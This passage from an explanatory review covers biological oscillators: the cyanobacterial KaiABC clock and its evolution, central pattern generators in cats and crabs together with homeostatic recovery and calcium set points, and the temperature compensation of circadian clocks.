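Cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic bacteria, have a much simpler clock. Its core is a ring of six copies of the protein KaiC, to which the proteins KaiA and KaiB bind. KaiA makes KaiC attach phosphate groups to itself. When enough phosphate has accumulated, KaiB binds to KaiC and captures KaiA, and KaiC loses its phosphate. KaiA is then free to start the next cycle. Mixed in a test tube with ATP, the three proteins repeat the cycle about once a day. *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators*, a review, notes that the oscillations died away in early mixtures but continue undamped for more than a week in the latest version.

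Light affects this clock through the cell's energy supply. Photosynthesis keeps ATP plentiful by day. In the dark, more of it is in the spent form, ADP, and the ratio of ATP to ADP alters the speed and amplitude of the phosphate cycle. Light also acts through KaiA, which binds quinones, small molecules that carry electrons during photosynthesis, only when they are oxidised. This binding makes KaiA sensitive to the onset of darkness, as Köbler, Schmelling and colleagues (2024) explain in *Two KaiABC systems control circadian oscillations in one cyanobacterium*.

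### Masking

Light can also change behaviour without shifting the clock. If the lights come on while a mouse is running in its wheel at night, the mouse usually stops, and it may start again as soon as the lights go off. This direct effect is called masking, and it can make an animal look entrained when its clock is still free-running.

The usual test to distinguish entrainment from masking is to put the animal in constant darkness. If its clock was entrained, the rhythm continues from the phase set by the light cycle. If the light was only masking the rhythm, activity reappears at whatever phase the free-running clock has drifted to.

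A rhythm that appears under a daily light cycle may disappear in constant light, so both conditions need testing. *Reconstruction of the ancient cyanobacterial proto-circadian clock system KaiABC* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three strains of the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus*, engineered so that a clock-controlled gene made the cells glow. One strain had modern *kai* genes, one had reconstructed ancient ones and one had none. All three glowed rhythmically in cycles of 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, even the one without *kai* genes, but only the strain with modern genes kept its rhythm in constant light.

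Testing for a rhythm in constant conditions does not distinguish a damped clock from a direct response to light, because both lose their rhythm. They differ in the hours after the light changes, when a damped clock continues to change for much of a day, whereas a direct response follows the light.

### Self-sustained and damped clocks under noise

Pittayakanchit and colleagues found that damped and self-sustained clocks keep time equally well under a clean cycle of light and dark. A simple damped clock has one resting state in the light and another in the dark. If it takes about 12 hours to move between them, it is still moving at dusk, so its state shows how much of the day has passed. If it reached the light state by noon, its state would be the same all afternoon. Accuracy under a clean cycle therefore does not explain why an organism would keep a clock that also runs without the cycle.

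The two designs behave differently once there is noise. Some noise comes from passing clouds, which make the light signal irregular, and some comes from random molecular events inside the cell, which matter more when there are fewer copies of the clock proteins.

The team simulated two Kai clocks. One followed the known chemistry of *Synechococcus elongatus*, a freshwater species with a self-sustained clock. The other followed the presumed chemistry of *Prochlorococcus marinus*, a smaller marine species that has no KaiA and whose clock is damped. The simulations treated each reaction as a separate random event and left out the clock's control over Kai protein production. A 24-hour light cycle controlled the ATP level. To imitate weather, the team varied the light intensity over many timescales, using a pattern from measurements in the Harvard Forest database. To vary the molecular noise,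 they changed the number of protein copies.

They scored each clock by mutual information, which measures how much the clock's state reveals about the true time of day:

I = H(time) − H(time, given the clock's state)

Here H is uncertainty, measured in bits. A clock that showed only whether it was day or night would provide 1 bit of information about the time if each lasted 12 hours, and one that showed only which of the 24 hours it was would provide 4.6 bits.

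With many protein copies and changeable weather, a population of damped clocks spread out much more than self-sustained ones, but with few copies and perfect weather, the self-sustained clocks spread out more. When the number of copies was gradually reduced under fixed weather conditions, the self-sustained clock scored higher at first, but its score fell sooner, and the damped clock did better at low enough copy numbers.

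The same test gave similar results beyond the Kai proteins, in published models of the clocks of *Neurospora*, the plant *Arabidopsis* and mammals, and in models of oscillators that aren't daily clocks, including the cell-division cycle and the repressilator, a synthetic gene circuit. Each model has a parameter that turns damped oscillations into self-sustained ones. Large self-sustained cycles did best when weather was the only noise and worst when molecular noise was high. Damped oscillations did the opposite, and small self-sustained cycles came in between.

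### Why one kind of resistance costs the other

The explanation uses the two-equation model of amplitude and phase, in which the clock moves round a loop of radius R. It adds a shift of the loop's centre by a distance L between day and night. The ratio L/R measures how strongly light drives the clock. Experiments support this picture, showing that Kai proteins follow one loop at daytime ATP levels and a shifted one at night-time levels.

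If the sky goes dark for 2.4 hours in the middle of the day, the state of a damped clock falls towards its night resting point until the light returns, and the clock loses about 4 hours. A self-sustained clock moves towards its night loop, which is close to its day loop if the light drives the clock weakly. In the worked example, the self-sustained clock loses only about half an hour.

Molecular noise has a different effect because it also pushes the state along the loop, so the phases of a population spread steadily through the day and again through the night. They draw together only at dawn and dusk, when the clocks move from one loop to the other and the variance of their phases falls by a factor s². The spreading and the narrowing balance when

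variance from molecular noise = ε²_int × T_half / (s² − 1)

where ε²_int is the rate of spreading and T_half is the length of the day or the night. If light drives the clock weakly, s² is close to 1 and the variance is large. The state of a damped clock moves towards a single point at all times, and this keeps its variance at about ε²_int multiplied by its relaxation time.

For weakly driven clocks, s² − 1 is proportional to L/R. The effect of weather also scales simply, and up to constant factors the two variances are

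from molecular noise: ε²_int / (L/R)

from weather: ε²_ext × (L/R)

where ε_ext is the relative size of the fluctuations in light. Halving L/R halves the error from weather and doubles the error from molecular noise. The product of the two variances is the same whatever the ratio, and their sum is smallest when L/R = ε_int/ε_ext. Noisy cells under steady light should therefore have strongly driven clocks, or damped ones in the extreme case, and quiet cells under changeable light should have large self-sustained cycles. The trade-off holds only for given levels of noise. A cell that can afford to make more copies of its clock proteins reduces the molecular noise itself.

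The same geometry affects how quickly a clock entrains. When the only noise was weather, the most precise clocks were the slowest to entrain, because they averaged the light signal over a longer period. Such clocks would be little affected by clouds but slow to recover from jet lag. When the only noise was molecular, the clocks that entrained fastest were also the most precise.

*Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* fit the prediction. A *Synechococcus* cell has an estimated 10,000 copies of KaiC, and a *Prochlorococcus* cell about 500. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to copy number, as assumed in the model, it is 20 times larger in *Prochlorococcus*. The open ocean may also be a more regular environment than fresh water, which would further favour a damped clock.

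Two species are a small sample, though, and the comparison of their clocks under noise comes from simulation. *Prochlorococcus* has also evolved a smaller cell and genome, so it could have lost part of its clock for reasons unrelated to timekeeping. Pittayakanchit and colleagues do cite experiments by Chew and colleagues suggesting that the *Synechococcus* clock is the less robust of the two to internal noise. The geometric argument is better supported than the evolutionary one because it reproduces the behaviour of many different models.

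### How the Kai clock became self-sustained

The damped clock of *Prochlorococcus* is probably a reduced version of a self-sustained one. In *From primordial clocks to circadian oscillators*, Pitsawong, Pádua and colleagues (2023) surveyed bacteria that have both KaiB and KaiC. They spot-checked the cyanobacteria for KaiA and found it in all of them except *Prochlorococcus marinus*, whose ancestors therefore probably had the protein and lost it. Its KaiC may also have changed. According to *The Cyst-Dividing Bacterium Ramlibacter tataouinensis TTB310 Genome Reveals a Well-Stocked Toolbox*, it stays phosphorylated in a test tube, even when KaiA from *Synechococcus* is added.

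Researchers have not entirely settled whether a Kai clock can sustain itself without KaiA. The review *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock* takes the existence of *Prochlorococcus* strains without the gene as a sign that it can. But one of the strains it names, MED4, has no free-running rhythm, according to Köbler and colleagues. The review also suggests that metabolic changes might drive the rhythm in such strains, in which case the clock would not be autonomous. In *Synechococcus*, too, *Damped circadian oscillation in the absence of KaiA in Synechococcus* reports that the oscillation remaining without KaiA dies away.

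KaiC is the oldest of the three proteins, perhaps 3.5 billion years old, and KaiA is the youngest. To find out how a clock could work before KaiA existed, Pitsawong and colleagues studied the purple bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, which has only KaiB and KaiC. Its KaiC has a tail about 50 amino acids longer than usual, and these tails join two rings of six KaiC molecules into a double ring. Without help, this KaiC attaches phosphate to itself 16 times faster than *Synechococcus* KaiC does with KaiA.

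At the high ATP level of daytime, this KaiC kept its phosphate. When the researchers imitated night with a mixture of 25% ATP and 75% ADP, it lost much of the phosphate if KaiB was present. When they restored the daytime mixture, it gained phosphate again. The proteins thus complete half a cycle and stop until the cell's energy supply changes again, like an hourglass that has to be turned over. These results came from test tubes. Living *Rhodobacter* shows sustained rhythms of gene activity, but nobody has removed its *kaiC* gene to find out whether these proteins are responsible. A related bacterium, *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, barely sustains a rhythm in constant conditions. *Evolution of KaiC-Dependent Timekeepers* (Ma, Mori and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless found that its *kaiC* gene helps it grow in 24-hour cycles.

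The crucial difference from *Synechococcus* is what controls the binding of KaiB. In *Rhodobacter*, KaiB binds when KaiC carries ADP, almost regardless of how much phosphate KaiC has attached to itself, so an outside change has to start each half of the cycle. In *Synechococcus*, the phosphate on KaiC determines when KaiB binds, and KaiB then removes KaiA and reverses the reaction, so each half of the cycle creates the conditions for the other. *Synechococcus* KaiC also uses ATP far more slowly, splitting about 15 molecules a day, compared with more than 1,500 for *Rhodobacter* KaiC bound to KaiB.

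The cyanobacterium *Synechocystis* has KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, plus extra versions of KaiB and KaiC. It was unclear how an extra pair could oscillate without its own KaiA. Köbler and colleagues identified a protein that fills this role, which resembles KaiA at one end and a different family of bacterial signalling proteins at the other. With this protein, the extra KaiC gained and lost phosphate in a daily cycle in a test tube. Living cells needed both sets of proteins to maintain a strong, self-sustained rhythm of about 24 hours.

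Researchers disagree by more than a billion years about when the self-sustained clock arose. They infer the sequences of ancient proteins from those of living species and make the proteins in the laboratory. *Evolutionary Origins of Self-sustained Kai Protein Circadian Oscillators* reports that the oldest KaiC lacked features essential for a rhythm. Its descendants acquired them around the Great Oxidation, when atmospheric oxygen rose about 2.3 billion years ago, and the common ancestor of today's photosynthetic cyanobacteria inherited a self-sustained clock. According to the Institute for Molecular Science's *Research team traces evolutionary history of bacterial circadian clock on ancient Earth* (2025), the ancient clock had a cycle of 18 to 20 hours because the Earth rotated faster then.

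Li and colleagues instead suggest that the self-sustained clock may have appeared less than 0.95 billion years ago. They reconstructed all three Kai proteins from about that time, when a day lasted about 18 hours. In test tubes, modern Kai proteins oscillated with a period of about 22 hours, but the ancient ones did not oscillate. They also argue that the ancient proteins could follow an 18-hour day, but their paper is inconsistent on this point. They report a clear rhythm under 9 hours of light and 9 of darkness in the results section, but the lack of one in the discussion.

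The earlier date seems better supported. A reconstruction can fail to oscillate because part of the inferred sequence is wrong, and in Li and colleagues' own experiments, changing a single amino acid weakened the response of modern KaiC to KaiA. A wrong sequence is much less likely to produce a working clock by accident.

A damped timer like that of *Rhodobacter* may preserve an old way of keeping time without being the direct ancestor of the *Synechococcus* clock. *Molecular Shape Evolution of Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock Protein KaiC*, a preprint, traces both to a loose, asymmetric ring that existed about 3.1 billion years ago. In one lineage, the ring became compact and symmetric over the next billion years, which led to the self-sustained clock. In the other, double rings formed within about half a billion years and later became faster enzymes that responded quickly to outside signals.

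## Central pattern generators as self-running nerve circuits

In the self-sustained clock of *Synechococcus*, each half of the cycle creates the conditions for the other. Some central pattern generators work similarly but complete a cycle in about a second.

### Evidence for a central rhythm

A chain of reflexes could also produce a rhythm. Bending a leg might send a sensory signal that makes the leg straighten, and straightening might trigger the next bend. Such a rhythm would stop if the leg could not move or if its sensory signals never reached the spinal cord.

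Graham Brown's experiments on cats in 1911 showed that stepping does not need a chain of reflexes. After he cut the spinal cord off from the brain and severed the legs' sensory nerves, the leg muscles could still contract in alternation. In 1961 Donald Wilson isolated the nervous system of a locust and found that it produced a rhythm resembling that of flight. A review by Golowasch begins its list of such circuits with Wilson's locusts and also includes the leech circuits for swimming and heartbeat.

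Later experiments eliminated movement by using paralysed animals or isolated spinal cords. The motor nerves still produced a walking pattern, which researchers call fictive locomotion. *Rare phenomena of central rhythm and pattern generation in a case of complete spinal cord injury* lists the conditions needed to start this pattern. Cats with a severed spinal cord needed the drug L-dopa and electrical stimulation of sensory nerve fibres. Cats without a working forebrain needed stimulation of the brainstem, and the isolated spinal cords of newborn mice needed serotonin and excitatory amino acids. The evidence from primates is weaker, because L-dopa and stimulation did not start the pattern in macaques with a freshly cut spinal cord.

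Central pattern generators produce their own timing, but most don't run without help. Many depend on neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that change how readily neurons fire and how strongly they affect one another. Useful movement also requires sensory feedback. If an object presses on top of a cat's foot as the leg swings forward, the cat lifts the foot higher. If the leg were bearing weight, the same response would make the cat fall, so the effect of a touch has to depend on the phase of the step.

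### Two groups that take turns

In 1914 Graham Brown proposed a mechanism for the rhythm, which Elzbieta Jankowska, Anders Lundberg and their colleagues later developed. As Shevtsova (2016) describes it, two populations of excitatory neurons, called half-centres, inhibit each other by way of inhibitory neurons. In a leg, one half-centre drives the muscles that bend it and the other drives the muscles that straighten it. Steady stimulation of both is enough to produce a rhythm:

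1. The bending half-centre fires slightly more strongly at first and silences the straightening one.
2. As it continues to fire, it tires, and its inhibition of the other half-centre weakens.
3. The straightening half-centre starts to fire and silences the bending one.
4. The straightening half-centre tires while the bending one recovers, and they swap again.

The silenced group can also start firing again before the active group's activity weakens. Inhibition slowly activates an inward current in some neurons, and this current may grow until they fire despite the inhibition.

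A simple model of the tiring version shows what sets the timing. Let the fatigue f of each group rise towards a maximum F while it fires and fall towards zero while it is silent, both with time constant T. The active group fires at a rate of 1 − f and inhibits the other group by w times that rate. The silent group starts to fire when

1 − f_silent > w(1 − f_active)

If w is greater than 1, the switch is abrupt, because the newly active group weakens its rival and so reduces the inhibition on itself. Once the alternation is regular,

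time between switches = T × ln[(w − 1 + F) / (1 − w(1 − F))]

With F = 0.8 and w = 2, the groups switch every 1.1T. If T is half a second, a full cycle takes 1.1 seconds. Stronger inhibition slows the rhythm, and at w = 3 the groups switch every 1.9T. If w is 5 or more, the active group never tires enough to release the other one and the rhythm stops. If w is below 1, both groups fire continuously.

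Neither group in this model would oscillate alone, but together they have a limit cycle. With w = 2, a small error in the groups' fatigue shrinks to a third at each switch, and so to a ninth over a full cycle. The bursts return to their normal length but may be permanently early or late.

### A pacemaker and its followers

The pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters, which does not rely on two equal groups of neurons, drives muscles in the pylorus, a part of the stomach that probably filters food. The circuit is part of a cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion. In the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, the ganglion has only 26 neurons, so researchers can identify the same cells in every animal.

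The rhythm begins with one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons. Electrical connections make these three fire together, and the AB neuron can produce bursts without rhythmic input. The other members of the circuit are the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and several pyloric constrictor (PY) neurons, which follow the pacemaker group. The cycle, which takes about a second, goes as follows:

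1. The AB and PD neurons fire a burst and inhibit the LP and PY neurons.
2. The burst ends. The LP neuron recovers first and fires on the rebound from inhibition, which holds back the PY neurons.
3. The PY neurons recover more slowly, then fire and cut off the LP neuron.
4. The pacemaker group fires again and silences both followers.

All the chemical connections in the circuit are inhibitory. The LP and PY neurons fire because their inhibition has ended, and their firing order depends on how quickly each recovers.

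The proportions of the cycle vary less than its speed. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs*, recorded the rhythm in more than 100 crabs. Cycle frequency varied considerably between animals, but the phase at which the LP neuron started to fire was unrelated to frequency. This makes sense if the muscles have to contract in the right order to move food through the pylorus, whether quickly or slowly.

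### Many settings, one rhythm

The rhythm depends on how much current each type of ion channel can carry in each neuron, and on the strength of each connection between neurons. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder systematically searched for combinations of these values that let a model of the pyloric circuit produce its three-part rhythm, and found that very different combinations produced nearly the same rhythm.

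Later models support this. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) collected model circuits whose bursts came in the same order with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 settings still varied over more than 94% of the range the search allowed.

The settings still matter. *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation from a biologically plausible ion channel expression model* (O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, 2014) points out that some channels can vary several-fold with no noticeable effect, while small changes in others are disastrous. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found the model rhythm less sensitive to changes in the strength of the connections than to changes in the neurons' own channels. The combination of settings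 usually matters more than any single one, since a change that would stop the rhythm by itself may be harmless if another change offsets it.

A crab can therefore keep its rhythm without restoring every channel to one exact value, which is useful because neurons constantly replace their channels. But the channel settings are hard to infer from the rhythm, and two circuits with similar rhythms can respond differently to the same damage. When O'Leary and colleagues deleted one type of calcium channel from model neurons with similar bursts, one neuron sped up and another fell silent.

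### What missed bursts reveal

Recordings of motor nerves show only a circuit's output, so the neurons that keep time could be separate from those that drive the muscles. Errors in the output can help locate the timekeeping neurons. During fictive locomotion, the motor neurons for a group of muscles sometimes miss one or more bursts, which is called a deletion.

Suppose bursts come every second and the one due at 3 seconds is missing. If the next burst arrives at 4 seconds, something kept time through the gap. If it arrives at 4.4 seconds, the disturbance probably reached the timer and shifted its phase, as a light pulse shifts a body clock.

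Lafreniere-Roula and McCrea (2005) examined deletions in cats without a working forebrain. In *Deletions of Rhythmic Motoneuron Activity During Fictive Locomotion and Scratch Provide Clues*, they report that the rhythm often resumed after a whole number of the original cycles, and could do so even when the electrical drive to the silent motor neurons had failed completely. The motor neurons for the opposing muscles usually stayed active, and their activity rose and fell somewhat at the original period.

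This is hard to explain if the half-centres drive the motor neurons directly. If one half-centre fell silent, the other would have no inhibition to end its burst, and the timing would be lost. Lafreniere-Roula and McCrea instead discuss a circuit with two layers. A single rhythm generator, which could itself be a pair of half-centres, sets the timing, and separate modules below it distribute the activity to the muscles. A failure in one module removes bursts without disturbing the rhythm generator. In other experiments on cats, stimulating sensory nerves often ended one phase of a step early or late, while the following steps kept their original timing. These results also fit the two-layer circuit.

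Some bursts will return on schedule by chance. If a return up to 10% of a cycle early or late counts as on time, one random restart in five will qualify, so "often" is persuasive only if it means much more than that. A disturbance could also reach the timer at a phase where it causes no lasting shift, and the burst would still return on time. The continued waxing and waning in the opposing muscles is better evidence because it shows a trace of the rhythm during the gap. *Hind limb motoneurons activity during fictive locomotion or scratching induced by pinna stimulation* also found that the cycle period persisted through deletions in cats treated with serotonin, but it had only a few cases.

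Such a timer could bring the legs back into step only if the disturbance had not shifted the timer as well.

### When the modulators disappear

The pyloric circuit receives its neuromodulators through a single nerve. Cutting this nerve leaves the circuit intact but removes these chemicals, which normally help it run. In 1998 Muriel Thoby-Brisson and John Simmers reported that the pyloric rhythm in lobsters recovered over several days after the cut, although the neuromodulators had not returned.

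Luther, Robie and colleagues (2003), in *Episodic Bouts of Activity Accompany Recovery of Rhythmic Output*, found a similar recovery in the Jonah crab. The rhythm slowed or stopped after the cut. Bouts of activity lasting 40 to 900 seconds began several hours later, and the rhythm resumed one or more days after the cut. Destroying the cut ends of the modulatory nerve fibres made no difference, so leftover modulators were probably not responsible.

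Hamood and colleagues challenged this result with a larger and more continuous set of recordings. Half an hour after the cut, the average frequency in 115 crabs had fallen from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles per second, but the rhythm had stopped in only nine. The team then followed 19 cut and nine intact preparations for six days. The rhythm in the cut preparations stayed slow, with abnormal phases, and even its fastest five-hour stretches looked much like the rhythm half an hour after the cut.

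The team also found two temporary changes that earlier researchers could have mistaken for recovery. Some preparations sped up for hours and then slowed again, which occasional recordings could miss. Changing the saline in the dish also sped up the rhythm for several hours. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* likewise found varied behaviour after the cut. About 30% of the data from its 141 preparations fell outside the normal, regular pattern.

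More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal of neuromodulators*, defended the idea of recovery. They measured the rhythm before the cut and three times in the following day, and briefly changed the temperature each time to test how stable the rhythm was. These were the average frequencies at 12 °C, in cycles per second:

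| Hours after the cut | Nerve intact | Nerve cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

After a day, the cut preparations had regained little of their speed. They ran at about half the frequency of the intact ones, and the gap would have been wider if the intact ones had not slowed too. The phases recovered much better and were mostly indistinguishable from those of intact preparations at the crabs' normal temperatures.

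The two laboratories agree that a large, lasting loss of speed is typical, but disagree about the phases. More-Potdar and Golowasch have direct evidence that the phases can recover within a day, but they didn't always recover in the six-day recordings. Both teams used wild crabs, caught years apart, and Hamood and colleagues warn that the crabs' earlier surroundings may affect the results. They also suggest testing many crabs whose rhythm stops completely, since recovery might be stronger after a complete stop.

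### Activity set points

If a circuit recovers without its modulators, something inside it must change. Tang, Hudson and Prinz (2012), in *Reducing the maximal calcium conductance in models of the pyloric network after decentralization prevents recovery*, write that recovery requires a target level of activity, a measure of how far the circuit is from that target, and a way to adjust the neurons or their connections.

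Calcium could provide the measure. It enters a neuron when the neuron is active, and it affects which genes the cell uses. O'Leary and colleagues turned this into a model in which average calcium controls the production of ion channels. In simplified form, for each type of channel i,

τᵢ × dmᵢ/dt = target calcium − actual calcium

τ_g × dgᵢ/dt = mᵢ − gᵢ

Here m is the amount of messenger RNA for the channel, g is the channel's maximum conductance, and the time constants τᵢ and τ_g set how fast m and g change. If the neuron is too quiet, its calcium is below the target, so m rises and the cell makes more channels until average calcium reaches the target. Engineers call this integral control, because the correction depends on the error added up over time.

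In the full model, calcium determines how fast the cell makes a regulatory molecule, and the cell breaks that molecule down at a fixed rate. The two rates balance at only one calcium level. This level is the target, so no part of the cell has to store it as a number.

Because every channel responds to the same accumulated error, channels that start at low levels settle in fixed ratios:

gᵢ / gⱼ ≈ τⱼ / τᵢ

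The time constants therefore determine the mix of channels, and the target determines how many the neuron makes before it stops. The final amounts still vary from one simulated neuron to another, so real cells may be able to find one of the many workable settings this way, without searching through them all.

O'Leary and colleagues built a pyloric circuit from such neurons and ran it 507 times from random starting points, and it developed a stable three-part rhythm in 99.6% of runs. They then added a current that silenced the pacemaker and stopped the rhythm in nearly every circuit. Channels and connections changed throughout the network, and 93.5% of the circuits regained the rhythm, even though each neuron responded only to its own calcium.

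However, the model regulates calcium, not the rhythm itself. When the team gave a single bursting neuron an extra current, it returned to its calcium target with a burst period 47% longer. When they instead deleted one type of calcium channel, the neuron fell silent, added channels until its calcium was back at the target, and then fired continuously instead of in bursts. In a different neuron, which normally fired continuously, deleting the same channel increased the firing rate, and the correction then silenced the neuron. The mechanism restored calcium to its target in both cases, but without the deleted channel, the same calcium level no longer corresponded to the same firing pattern.

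Set points could explain the disputed recovery in crabs. In this explanation, the loss of modulators reduces activity, calcium falls, and the neurons make channels until activity returns. The preparations that slow down most should then have the strongest stimulus to recover, but Hamood and colleagues found that very slow preparations tended to stay slow. The missing modulators may also affect recovery directly. *Activity and neuromodulatory input contribute to the recovery of rhythmic output after decentralization* (2009) argues that recovery depends on both modulators and activity.

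Newer simulations suggest that the link between a calcium target and a particular rhythm is even looser. In *Relative timescale of channel voltage dependence and channel density regulation impacts assembly*, Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2025) let model neurons adjust both the number of their channels and the voltages at which those channels open. A simulated 2.5-fold rise in the potassium outside the cell stopped all 20 neurons from firing normally. The neurons that recovered met the same calcium targets, but the period and shape of their bursts depended on how fast the voltages could adjust. According to the paper's text, eight of the neurons could recover only if the voltages adjusted, but according to a figure caption, all 20 recovered without this adjustment, so the difference between the bursts is a more reliable result than the number of recoveries.

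A strict set point would also tend to cancel the effects of neuromodulators, which work by changing activity. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* (2026) presents a model that avoids this conflict by making the modulation depend on the neuron's activity.

Experiments on living fruit flies only partly support the calcium model. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* (2019) found that flies without a particular potassium channel compensate in a way specific to that channel, which a single calcium-based regulator would not explain. In *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* (2025), researchers added a bacterial sodium channel to neurons that store memories of smells. They expected the neurons to become more excitable, but the neurons fired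 less and the flies failed to learn to avoid a smell. When the channel was present only in adulthood, the calcium response to smells was abnormal after two days but normal after four, except in the cell bodies. In flies that had it throughout development, the response did not recover.

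## Temperature compensation in clocks and nerve circuits

A light pulse acts on an oscillator at a few points. A change in temperature alters the speed of every reaction in it at once, and can last for months. Biologists measure the effect with Q10, the factor by which a rate changes when the temperature rises by 10 °C. From the rates at any two temperatures T₁ and T₂,

Q10 = (rate at T₂ / rate at T₁)^(10/(T₂ − T₁))

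Most biochemical reactions have a Q10 of 2 to 3, but Sasai (2022), in *Role of the reaction-structure coupling in temperature compensation*, gives a Q10 between 0.9 and 1.1 for the circadian clocks of many organisms. If a clock with a 24-hour period had a Q10 of 2, warming it by 10 °C would shorten the period to 12 hours. The period would be 21.8 hours with a Q10 of 1.1 and 26.7 hours with a Q10 of 0.9.

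Even small differences in Q10 matter, because light can shift a clock by only a limited amount each day. If that limit is an hour, the clock's own period has to stay between 23 and 25 hours. A temperature change of 0.6 °C in either direction would take a 24-hour clock out of that range if its Q10 were 2, whereas with a Q10 of 1.1 it would take a change of more than 4 °C.

Pittendrigh found that fruit flies kept in constant darkness emerged from their pupal cases on a 24-hour rhythm at temperatures from 16 to 26 °C, as *Time-Series RNA Sequencing Reveals Temperature-Specific and Temperature-Compensated Circadian Genes in Drosophila* recounts. Mammalian clocks are just as steady, although they rarely face such temperature changes. *Beyond the light-driven pacemaker*, a review, cites recordings in which slices of rat suprachiasmatic nucleus had a period of 23.9 hours at 37 °C and 23.7 hours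 at 31 °C, for a Q10 of 0.99.

Temperature compensation keeps some feature of a rhythm nearly constant while temperature changes the rates of the underlying reactions. In a circadian clock, that feature is the period. Delayed feedback loops are not automatically temperature-compensated. Kon, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Na+/Ca2+ exchanger mediates cold Ca2+ signaling conserved for temperature-compensated circadian rhythms* that the gene loop that times the formation of body segments in embryos has a Q10 of 2 to 3, meaning that it runs two to three times faster when the temperature rises by 10 °C.

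### Opposing reactions

In 1957 Hastings and Sweeney found that the clock of the alga *Gonyaulax* (now *Lingulodinium*) ran slightly slower when they warmed it. A clock made only of temperature-insensitive reactions could not slow down in response to warming. They suggested that warming speeds up some reactions that shorten the period and others that lengthen it, and that the two effects nearly cancel.

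Suppose that one reaction with rate k₁ speeds the clock up, another with rate k₂ slows it down, and

clock speed ∝ k₁² / k₂

Doubling both rates doubles the clock's speed, so if both reactions have the same Q10, the clock has that Q10 too. For the clock's speed to stay constant as temperature changes, the reaction that slows it must be more sensitive to temperature than the one that speeds it up. For example, if k₁ has a Q10 of 2 and k₂, the rate of the slowing reaction, has a Q10 of 4, the clock's Q10 is 2²/4 = 1.

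A single mutation could upset this balance. If it lowered the Q10 of k₂ from 4 to 3, the clock's Q10 would rise to 1.33, and 10 °C of warming would shorten a 24-hour period to 18 hours. *Understanding the temperature response of biological systems* (2026) similarly objects that perfect compensation is lost when a model's parameters or an organism's genes change.

Some clocks contain opposing reactions of this kind. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, the clock protein CCA1 binds more strongly to its target genes at higher temperatures. The enzyme CK2 weakens this binding, and its effect also grows with temperature. In *The Functional Interplay between Protein Kinase CK2 and CCA1 Transcriptional Activity*, Portolés and Más (2010) changed the balance with mutations, extra CK2 and drugs, and each altered the plants' temperature compensation. This shows that the pair contributes to compensation, though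 damage to other parts of a clock can also upset it.

Kon and colleagues found an opposing process in mammalian cells by testing drugs at 32 °C and 37 °C. Many changed the clock's period in the same direction at both temperatures. But drugs that blocked either the enzyme CaMKII or the sodium–calcium exchanger, a protein that moves calcium across the cell membrane, shortened the period at 37 °C and lengthened it at 32 °C.

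The team proposes that cooling makes the exchanger let more calcium into the cell. The calcium activates CaMKII, which speeds up the cycle of clock-gene activity. Purified CaMKII is slower in the cold, with a Q10 of 2.9, but in cells the extra calcium more than compensates, so the enzyme's activity has a Q10 of 0.78. Between 32 and 35 °C, the clock in untreated cells had a Q10 of 0.89. Blocking the exchanger raised it to 1.49, and blocking CaMKII raised it to 2.01.

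These figures extrapolate from a difference of only 3 °C, which magnifies any error in the measured periods. The drugs also weakened the rhythm, so a loss of compensation is hard to separate from general damage to the clock. Kon and colleagues found signs of the same signalling in flies, plants and cyanobacteria, and suggest that it is a shared mechanism. It can't be the only one, since the purified Kai clock remains temperature-compensated in a test tube without cell membranes.

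### One insensitive step

The Kai clock runs in a test tube with only three proteins and ATP, so its temperature compensation must arise from these components. KaiC splits ATP very slowly, at a rate that barely changes with temperature. Mutant forms of KaiC that split ATP faster also produce shorter periods. If this step sets the clock's period, the effects of temperature on the faster reactions around it need not cancel out.

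In *Conformational rearrangements of the C1 ring in KaiC*, Mukaiyama, Furuike and colleagues (2018) showed how splitting ATP could control the cycle's timing. KaiC consists of two stacked rings, and KaiB can attach to one of them only after that ring has split ATP and changed shape. With plenty of KaiB present, it attached at a rate of about 0.5 per hour, or 12 per day, close to the rate at which the same KaiC split ATP. When the team replaced ATP with a similar molecule that KaiC can't split, KaiC and KaiB formed no stable complex.

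Sasai cautions that ATP splitting and speed are correlated across mutants, but that researchers still need to show that one causes the other. Even if they show this, they must also explain why ATP splitting is so insensitive to temperature.

In mammals, the main candidate for temperature compensation is casein kinase 1, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to the clock protein PER2. Phosphate at one site marks PER2 for destruction, while phosphate at another protects it. If warming shifts the balance towards protection, PER2 can last about as long in the warm as in the cold. Sasai also cites evidence that the kinase's action on PER2 is insensitive to temperature because of how the enzyme works.

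Either version could stabilise the period. *Understanding the temperature response of biological systems* describes a simple model of a gene feedback loop in which the period depends almost entirely on how fast molecules break down. If warming does not speed up breakdown, the period stays nearly the same, even if the cell makes the molecules faster.

In Kon and colleagues' experiments, a drug that inhibits casein kinase 1 lengthened the period without making it more sensitive to temperature. This does not rule out the switch, because a drug that slows the enzyme equally at both sites would leave the balance between them unchanged.

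### A longer loop in the warm

Warming could also make the oscillations larger. If the system's state changes twice as fast but travels twice as far in each cycle, the period stays the same.

Sasai applies this idea to the Kai clock. Replacing a single amino acid near the boundary between KaiC's two rings can change the period to anything from 15 to 158 hours. Smaller amino acids there, which should loosen the connection between the rings, give longer periods. He suggests that heat also loosens this connection by increasing thermal motion, which weakens the negative feedback. The oscillations would then become larger and slower, offsetting the faster reactions.

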